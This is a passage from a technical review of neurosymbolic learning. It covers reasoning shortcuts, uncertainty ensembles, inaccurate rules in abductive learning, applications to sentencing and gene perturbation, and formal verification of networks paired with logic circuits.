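On Kand-Logic, the comparison with systems trained without labels is less informative because those systems failed at the task itself. They got 50% of the yes-or-no answers right, which is no better than guessing. Pretraining does almost as well as prototypes on concepts, but DeepProbLog answers 99% of the questions correctly with prototypes and 81% with pretraining.

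On Kand-Logic, pretraining with concept labels gave DeepProbLog a concept score of 58% when one network handled both the shape and the colour of each object, and 91% with separate networks for shape and colour. Without concept labels, separating the networks made no difference. The prototype system cut out the shapes with an object detector trained on the same labelled examples, which would be harder to do with real photographs.

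The method needs a label for nearly every concept. When Andolfi and Giunchiglia left one concept in Kand-Logic without a labelled example, DeepProbLog's score fell from 94% to 65%, and when they left out two, it fell to 42%. The system starts the prototypes for the unlabelled concepts at random points around the average of the known ones.

The driving results are weak. The concept score doubles, but only to 16%, and the accuracy of the predicted actions falls from 76% to 63%. DeepProbLog scored 39.4% on the same collection in the 2023 experiments, so these scores evidently depend heavily on the set-up. Some concepts are very rare; an obstructing person, for example, appears in only 116 of 16,080 frames. The labels are also doubtful. Annotators marked pedestrians only when they were the reason for stopping, so a frame with people crossing at a red light can be labelled as having no pedestrian,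 and a network that recognised them would lose points.

For abductive learning, the paper tests pretraining and concept labels but not prototypes. Together they raised the digit score from 3% to 93% and the accuracy of the sums from 70% to 90%. The 90% is what 95% digit accuracy would predict. The F1 score for the sums was only 17%, which Andolfi and Giunchiglia take as a sign that the concepts don't work well with the final task. The low score may instead come from averaging F1 over classes. The training data contain only the sums 6, 10 and 12, and if the test data do too, a few errors spread over other sums would add many classes with a score of zero.

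### Vision-language models as the perception part

A *vision-language model* takes images and text as input and outputs text. It has already learned many concepts from its training data, so it may not need to learn them from labels. Chen, Vergari and Zhao (2026), in *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?*, used such a model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to list the objects in an image. A logic circuit compiled from the rules then computed the answer. The model was not trained on the final answers, so it couldn't learn a shortcut from them.

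They used rsbench to generate images for addition, for the parity of a row of binary digits, and for a shape task, which is to decide whether all objects of the same shape have the same colour. They then trained the model further on concept labels, using only the images with the fewest objects. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after this training.

| Task | Concepts, before | Answers, before | Concepts, after | Answers, after |
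|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 3-digit numbers | 54.5 | 54.6 | 86.5 | 86.5 |
| Addition, 7-digit numbers | 52.1 | 52.1 | 53.1 | 53.1 |
| Parity, 3 digits | 97.1 | 97.4 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| Parity, 7 digits | 48.8 | 60.3 | 74.9 | 83.8 |
| Shapes, 3 objects | 91.5 | 96.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Shapes, 7 objects | 62.4 | 92.2 | 85.8 | 97.4 |

With seven shapes, the untrained system answered 92% of the questions correctly but scored only 62% on the concepts. Many right answers therefore come with wrong reasons, which is the same problem users face with a learned shortcut, though this gap wasn't learned. A misread colour often leaves the yes-or-no answer unchanged. Addition has almost no gap, because a misread digit nearly always changes the sum.

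Concept labels for small images usually helped with larger ones too, but hardly at all with seven-digit numbers. Training the model directly on the answers worked much worse, reaching 79.7% on sums of three-digit numbers and 2.5% on five-digit numbers. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is small by the standards of 2026, and Chen and colleagues found that a 32-billion-parameter version recognised concepts much better, so newer models would probably narrow the gap. Users would still have to check whether a model recognises specialist concepts that rarely appear in its training data.

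### Systems that admit doubt

If the data don't determine the concepts and nobody can label them, a system can at least report which concepts are uncertain. BEARS, which Marconato and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains an *ensemble* of 5 to 10 concept networks. Each has to predict the task labels well. One extra loss term rewards the networks for learning different concepts, and another spreads out their predictions. BEARS then averages the networks' probabilities for complete concept assignments.

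In the example with the digits 0 to 4, three readings fit, and a perfect ensemble would contain all three equally often. The table shows what a user would see from this ensemble and from a single network that has learned the shortcut of reading 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2 and 3.

| Images | Single network | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0 + 1 = 1, certain | 0 + 1 = 1, certain |
| 2 and 3 | 3 + 2 = 5, certain | 5, certain; the digits are 2 and 3, 3 and 2, or 4 and 1, one third each |
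| 3 and 4 (a new pair) | 2 + 3 = 5, certain | 7, 5 or 3, one third each |

For the images of 2 and 3, the ensemble's output indicates that the sum is reliable but the digits are not. For the new pair, it indicates that the sum may be unreliable too. The single network gets both digits wrong, and its output doesn't indicate that they are unreliable.

A system is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often it is right. On images of 2, 3 and 4, the single network always gives a wrong digit a probability of 100%. The ensemble gives each of three digits a probability of one third, and one of the three is always correct, so it is calibrated. Real ensembles are only approximately calibrated, because they may miss some readings or find one more often than another. According to Marconato and colleagues, BEARS made several systems much better at identifying which of their concepts were affected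 by shortcuts. It also did better than MC dropout and the Laplace approximation, two common ways of estimating a network's uncertainty.

The average has to represent which digits belong together. Van Krieken and colleagues showed that a model that predicts each concept independently can't do this, but an ensemble of such models can. Van Krieken's group also developed NeSyDM, which replaces the ensemble with a single diffusion model. It fills in the concepts over several steps, so later predictions can depend on earlier ones.

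Uncertainty estimates can reduce the number of labels needed to correct the concepts, although the estimates alone don't correct them. In the example, the ensemble's predictions are confident for 0 and 1 and uncertain for 2, 3 and 4, so a person would label one of the uncertain images. Labelling a single 2 rules out both wrong readings and also determines 3 and 4.

### Tests that reveal wrong concepts

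Several tests can reveal a shortcut that label accuracy hides, and some of them need no concept labels.

| Test | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Counting the readings that fit | The rules and the concept combinations in the training data | Which reading a network will learn |
| Comparing separately trained networks | Several training runs | Networks that share the same wrong reading |
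| Checking which outputs the network uses | Knowledge of which concepts occur | Exchanged concepts |
| Applying the concepts to new rules | Final labels for the new task | Errors that cancel out there too |
| Concept accuracy and confusion matrices | Concept labels for a sample | Rare concepts and combinations outside the sample |

Users can run the first of these tests before training with countrss, a program in the rsbench suite. It represents a reading as a table of zeros and ones, with a row for each true concept and a column for each predicted one. It then writes the requirements as a logical formula whose solutions are the readings that fit, and uses an approximate counter to estimate their number within a chosen error. The method assumes that the network processes objects separately, because otherwise the formula becomes far too large. Takemura and colleagues (2026) offer a procedure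 that tests only whether any shortcut exists, by checking whether the right reading is the only solution.

If trained networks predict the same labels but disagree about the concepts, at least one has the wrong concepts. Agreement doesn't prove that the concepts are right, because two networks that both learned to use only 3, 5 and 7 for the even and odd digits would agree on every image and misread all of them.

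That failure would show up in a measure called *concept collapse*, which is one minus the share of possible outputs that the network uses. A network that uses three of ten outputs has a collapse of 0.70, which is the figure for DeepProbLog with the entropy term. Marconato and colleagues list collapse among the measures that require concept labels, but by their formula, a user who knows that all ten digits occur in the data can calculate it without labels by counting the different outputs. The measure doesn't detect swapped concepts, because a network that exchanges 0 with 5 and 1 with 6 still uses all ten outputs and so has a collapse of zero.

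New rules have to be chosen carefully. If a network reads a 2 as a 3 and a 3 as a 2, multiplying the two digits won't reveal the mistake, because 2 × 3 and 3 × 2 are equal, but subtracting the second from the first will.

A small labelled sample is still the most informative test. If a network correctly classifies 30 randomly chosen images of a concept, its error rate is unlikely to be above 10%, because a network with an error rate that high would have at most a 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, chance of getting all 30 right. A shortcut that misclassifies every 4 would be obvious after two or three images of a 4. Accuracy can mislead for rare concepts. The 21 driving concepts are each present in about 12% of training frames on average, so a network that always predicted "absent" would be about 88% accurate, but its F1 score for the presence of each concept would be zero.

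A *confusion matrix* counts how often the network assigns each possible output to each true concept, which also shows whether an error is easy to repair. If the network has only swapped concepts, a person can rename its outputs and use it without further training, but renaming can't separate digits that the network has merged into one output.

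## What has been checked when these systems are put to use

In digit addition, the rules are certainly right, and anyone can see whether an image shows a 3. Most tasks that call for an explanation lack these advantages. Legal rules have exceptions, databases of gene regulation contain mistakes, and sometimes only a specialist can judge the concepts. Researchers have tried abductive learning in both law and gene regulation. Others have verified how a probabilistic system with traffic rules responds to small changes in its camera image.

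| Task | Concepts | Rules | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft sentencing | Factors in a judgment, such as voluntary surrender | Legal rules that determine the length of the sentence | 687 court records |
| Gene perturbation | None between the input and the answer | Known activations and inhibitions between genes | 89,357 samples in the largest data set |
| Legal disputes | Types of dispute in a pleading | 166 rules linking the types | 1,000 labelled and 2,000 unlabelled sentences |
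| Driving | Red light, car in front, braking, accelerating | Brake for a red light or a car in front, and never brake and accelerate together | 3,143 video frames |

### Sentencing factors

A group from Nanjing University first applied ABL to theft sentencing in 2020, and Hu and colleagues used the same records for their curriculum method. The method is semi-supervised. The language model first trains on part of the records. Abduction then revises the factors the model predicts for the rest until the rules produce the court's sentence.

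A lawyer could check such a prediction fairly easily, because the text of the judgment shows whether the defendant surrendered and the rules give the rest of the calculation. But the length of the sentence alone may not show which factors applied. If the rules shorten a sentence equally for surrendering and for repaying the victim, a model that confused the two would still predict the right sentence.

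The published results give a reason to measure the factors separately. When ordinary ABL was pretrained on 50% of the data instead of 10%, its F1 score on the factors rose from 0.895 to 0.910, but its average error in sentence length also rose, from 0.762 to 0.773. Both changes are about the size of the spread between runs, so better factors probably don't make the sentences worse. But the sentence error alone would not show the improvement in the factors.

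*Judicial Sentencing Prediction Based on Hybrid Models and Two-Stage Learning Algorithms* (2025) adds a neural network to a model of the sentencing rules for intentional injury, to capture influences that the guidelines don't mention. This may improve predictions, but nobody can explain the network's contribution to a predicted sentence to a defendant by citing a rule.

### Genes, and how to weigh data against a database

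*Adaptive Data-Knowledge Alignment in Genetic Perturbation Prediction* (Xiang and Ai, 2025) predicts how switching off one gene in a cell, or making it more active, affects the others. The rules come from databases that record which genes activate or inhibit which others. Effects along a path combine like signs in multiplication. If gene A inhibits B and B inhibits C, more activity in A means less in B and therefore more in C.

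These rules are much less reliable than the rules of arithmetic. Xiang and Ai found that 42–71% of the regulatory relationships in experimental data were missing from the databases, and at least 14% contradicted them. The experiments are noisy too, so neither source can simply be trusted over the other.

Their system, ALIGNED, makes two predictions for every gene, one with a neural network and one with the rules. Both predict whether the gene's activity will fall, stay the same or rise. A second network, the adaptor, then picks one of the two predictions for each gene. Three terms in its training loss guide the choice:

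- a penalty for disagreeing with the database
- a penalty for taking more than 30% of the predictions from the rules
- a weight for each gene that favours the rules where they are likely to be reliable

Half of that weight depends on how often the rules agreed with the training data for the gene. Another 20% depends on how many interactions the database lists for it, and the last 30% on how many annotations it has in a separate gene catalogue.

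The adaptor's choices look sensible. It used the rules 13% of the time where the database recorded no curation effort and about 32% of the time where curation was extensive. It had no access to the curation records, but it did have the annotation counts, which may well correlate with curation effort.

The effect on accuracy is mixed. On the largest data set, ALIGNED scored 0.515 against the experimental results after one round of alignment, ahead of the best competing method at 0.488, but its neural network scored 0.539 without the rules. In a separate test, replacing the database with random interactions raised the score from 0.510 to 0.561. Xiang and Ai attribute this to the adaptor falling back on the network. On the bacterium *E. coli*, with only 506 samples, the rules raised the score from 0.331 to 0.387 with a simple network and from 0.377 to 0.388 with a more elaborate one.

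ALIGNED also edits the database to fit its combined predictions, with a penalty on the number of changes. This makes one of its main measures, consistency with the database, hard to interpret. In the *E. coli* experiment with the more elaborate network, the first round of edits raised consistency from 0.371 to 0.452 but the score against the data did not change, so the improvement came from editing the database.

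A biologist could inspect the paths behind a prediction, the source chosen for each gene, and the list of edits. There is some evidence that the edits are useful. Xiang and Ai removed well-supported interactions in three trials, and ALIGNED restored 31 of 33. The trials didn't measure how many false interactions ALIGNED may have added. In another test, they corrupted a network of 113,056 interactions and tried to recover it from synthetic data. The F1 score stayed above 0.7 with up to 40% noise, but the original network had generated the data, so recovery from real experiments would be harder.

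### What false rules do to the concepts

In *Safe Abductive Learning in the Presence of Inaccurate Rules*, Yang, Shao and colleagues (2024) added false rules to the knowledge base for digit addition. The labels were still sums, but the knowledge base also allowed subtraction, multiplication and division for single digits, and multiplication for two-digit numbers.

Each extra rule lets more readings fit the same label. With addition alone, five ordered pairs of digits fit a label of 4. Multiplication adds two pairs (1 and 4, in either order), subtraction adds five, such as 9 and 5, and division adds one, 8 and 2, for a total of 13.

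| Method | Single digits, % correct | Two-digit numbers, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network without rules | 96.8 ± 0.2 | 60.5 ± 2.7 |
| DeepProbLog | 21.8 ± 7.1 | 48.3 ± 0.5 |
| ABL | 20.8 ± 0.9 | 16.7 ± 0.9 |
| ABLSim | 86.4 ± 9.7 | 57.1 ± 0.6 |
| Logic tensor networks | 79.0 ± 0.4 | 53.4 ± 2.6 |
| Safe-ABL | 99.0 ± 0.1 | 98.1 ± 0.1 |

All the older methods did worse than a network with no rules. Yang and colleagues tested these methods with the correct rules, so the low scores come from training the digit networks with false rules.

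Their own method, Safe-ABL, gives each doubtful rule i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, starting at 0.5. An assignment z that breaks a trusted rule gets no probability. For the others,

Q(z | y) ∝ 1 − Π (1 − wᵢ), over the doubtful rules that z and the label y satisfy.

Suppose the label is 4 and the doubtful rules are addition and multiplication, each with a starting weight of 0.5. The pair 2 and 2 satisfies both rules, so it initially scores 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 before rescaling. The pair 1 and 3 satisfies only addition and scores 0.5, as does 1 and 4, which satisfies only multiplication. Training adjusts both the weights and the network to bring Q into line with the network's predictions. If the network often recognises pairs like 1 and 3 in examples labelled 4, the weight for addition goes up. If the weights reach 1 for addition and 0 for multiplication, the pair 1 and 4 scores 0.

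In the experiments, the weights of the true rules rose and those of the false ones fell. Both of Safe-ABL's scores correspond to about 99.5% accuracy on single digits. An expert can read the final weights as a list of rules to review. However, it isn't always possible to tell a wrong rule from wrong concepts using the data. For example, an ABL network that swaps 0 and 1 learns xnor instead of xor.

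DeepProbLog can express something similar. Its experiment with wrong labels used a learnable probability of noise, and a programmer could attach such a probability to each doubtful rule. The comparison used the older systems without any such check.

Yang and colleagues also ran a test on noughts and crosses, in which the system is given a picture of a finished game and has to determine whether "x" has won. The knowledge base contained the eight real winning lines and up to 60 false ones. If "x" fills a false line but no real one, the board is labelled "not won", so abduction has to change a symbol that the network had classified correctly. As false lines were added, ABLSim and logic tensor networks became less accurate than the plain network, while Safe-ABL stayed accurate. DeepProbLog was too slow to include in the comparison.

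The legal dispute task is a more realistic test. The system reads a sentence from a Chinese pleading and decides what the parties are arguing about, such as child support or alimony. Yang and colleagues collected 166 rules but wrote that they lacked the expertise to guarantee that the rules were correct. One rule requires two types of dispute to occur together, which they usually do, but not always.

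Safe-ABL reached a macro-F1 score of 66.1%, compared with 64.4% for a model trained only on the labelled sentences and 64.2% for the 2020 version of ABL. Macro-F1 counts every type of dispute equally. The improvement is about as large as the spread between runs, so these rules helped a little at most. An expert could still use the learned weights to decide which of the 166 rules to read first.

Rules that a machine produces need the same scrutiny. Yang and colleagues mention word lists for sentiment analysis and rules mined from knowledge graphs as likely sources of errors. *A rule-general abductive learning by rough sets* (Guo and Li, 2023) derives rules from tables of data, then corrects and shortens them, which reduces the work for experts. Someone still has to check whether such a rule is true of the subject or only reflects a chance pattern in the data.

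### Correcting a concept or a rule

When a system gets a concept wrong, a user can replace it and recompute the answer. In the earlier example of two images that add up to 1, the query probability was 0.50. If a person confirms that image `b` shows a 1, only the 0.8 chance that image `a` shows a 0 still counts, and the probability becomes

0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.80

No retraining is necessary. A lawyer could also add a voluntary surrender that the model had missed and recalculate the sentence. The correction applies only to that case, so the network will misread the next similar input too unless a developer adds the correction to the training data.

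Editing a rule affects every case. Hinnerichs and colleagues argue that people can freely change the knowledge base and add to it without retraining, because it is separate from the inference procedure. For example, replacing `D1+D2` with `D1*D2` in DeepProbLog's addition program makes it multiply the digits. One measured example of changing the program around a network is DeepProbLog's transfer from single digits to two-digit numbers.

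Correcting the rules after training can fail if the network learned its concepts under the wrong ones. In the experiment with false rules, DeepProbLog and ABL were trained with the wrong rules and then given the right ones, but they still got only about a fifth of the single-digit sums right. An expert who finds a mistake in the rules should therefore also suspect the learned concepts, and may have to retrain the network.

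There is much less evidence about whether experts would find the mistakes. The experiments by Yang and colleagues and by Xiang and Ai test whether software can detect or repair faulty rules. Neither study had a lawyer or a biologist look for errors in the system's reasoning and correct them.

### Passing bounds through the circuit

Developers may also want to be sure that a small change in the input can't change the answer. Testing can try only some of the possible changes, but a verifier checks all of them up to a limit, for example every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than ε.

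Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025) verify a network and its rules together in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*. They start with an interval for each pixel and calculate intervals through every layer of the network, which gives the lowest and highest possible value for each output. They then pass these output intervals through the arithmetic circuit that computes the query probability.

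Suppose this shows that no digit probability in the addition example can move by more than 0.05.

| Network output | Original | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image a shows 0 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Image a shows 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Image b shows 0 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Image b shows 1 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

Putting these values into the circuit gives

lowest P(sum = 1) = 0.75 × 0.55 + 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.42

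highest P(sum = 1) = 0.85 × 0.65 + 0.15 × 0.25 = 0.59

To certify the answer, the verifier must also show that no other sum can have a probability above 0.42. The probability of a sum of 0, for instance, is at most 0.85 × 0.25, or about 0.21.

These bounds are exact because each output appears only once in the formula. When an output appears more than once, the intervals can be too wide. In DeepProbLog's coin task, the probability that two coins match is h₁h₂ + (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the probabilities of heads. If both lie between 0.4 and 0.6, each product lies between 0.16 and 0.36, so the calculated interval for the total is 0.32 to 0.72. The true range is 0.48 to 0.52. The calculated interval is wider because it allows h₁ to be high in one product and low in the other, although h₁ must have the same value in both.

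The exact extremes always occur where every output is at one end of its interval. But n outputs have 2ⁿ such combinations, and Manginas and colleagues show that finding the exact bounds is NP-hard even after compiling the circuit. Calculating with intervals takes far less work and is safe because it never leaves out a possible value, but some answers fail the check even though no permitted change would affect them.

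To measure that tradeoff, Manginas and colleagues tested the addition of up to six digits, using a network that recognised 98% of digits correctly. The table shows the percentage of test examples certified at ε = 0.001.

| Bounds through the circuit | 2 digits | 3 digits | 4 digits | 5 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 90.60 | 86.17 | 81.33 | 78.31 |
| Intervals | 90.60 | 86.11 | 81.21 | 76.67 |

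Using intervals for the rules loses little compared with the exact method. Both methods use intervals inside the neural network, so the comparison covers only the rules. The exact method certified nothing within 72 hours for five or six digits at ε = 0.01, while the interval method finished every setting. Marabou, an exact verifier for neural networks, took 314 seconds per image for the digit network alone.

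The driving experiment uses dashcam video. One network detects red lights and cars in front, and another chooses between braking and accelerating. The circuit computes the probability that their outputs obey the traffic rules:

P = P(brake) + P(accelerate) × (1 − P(red light)) × (1 − P(car in front))

With probabilities of 0.7 for braking, 0.3 for accelerating, 0.6 for a red light and 0.8 for a car, P is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.724. A frame passes if P stays above 0.5 for every permitted change to the image.

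| Largest change per pixel, ε | 0.00001 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frames certified | 96.8% | 92.7% | 82.6% | 6.2% | 0% |

Verifying each frame, which has 230,400 input values, took about 0.09 seconds. That is impressive for a formal guarantee, but the guarantee covers only tiny changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is common, one brightness step in an ordinary image file is about 0.004, four times the largest change in the table. Rain on the lens would change the image far more than that. Manginas and colleagues expect that training the networks with verification in mind would allow guarantees for much larger changes. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) says that guarantees for neural networks often depend on simplified assumptions or heavy computation.

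### What a certificate about a red light covers

The traffic rules refer to the network's `red light` output, and a verifier has no other access to the road. Suppose the car approaches a real red light, but the detector gives it a probability of only 0.01, with another 0.01 for a car in front. The second network accelerates with probability 0.99. Then

P = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.98

so the system almost certainly obeys its rules while driving through the light. Even if every output could move by 0.05, the lower bound would be 0.83, and the frame would pass. A car that always braked would pass too, with a probability of 1.

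*TorchLean* (2026) describes a related problem in the code. A mistake in exporting a network can lead a verifier to produce a valid certificate for a slightly different network from the one in use. TorchLean addresses this by using one formal definition of the network for both running and verifying it.

Both networks in the driving experiment were trained on labelled frames, and the detector was 97.2% accurate on the test set. This is good evidence, separate from the certificates, that the detector's outputs mean roughly what their names suggest. A detector trained only through the traffic rules could receive the same certificates without that evidence.
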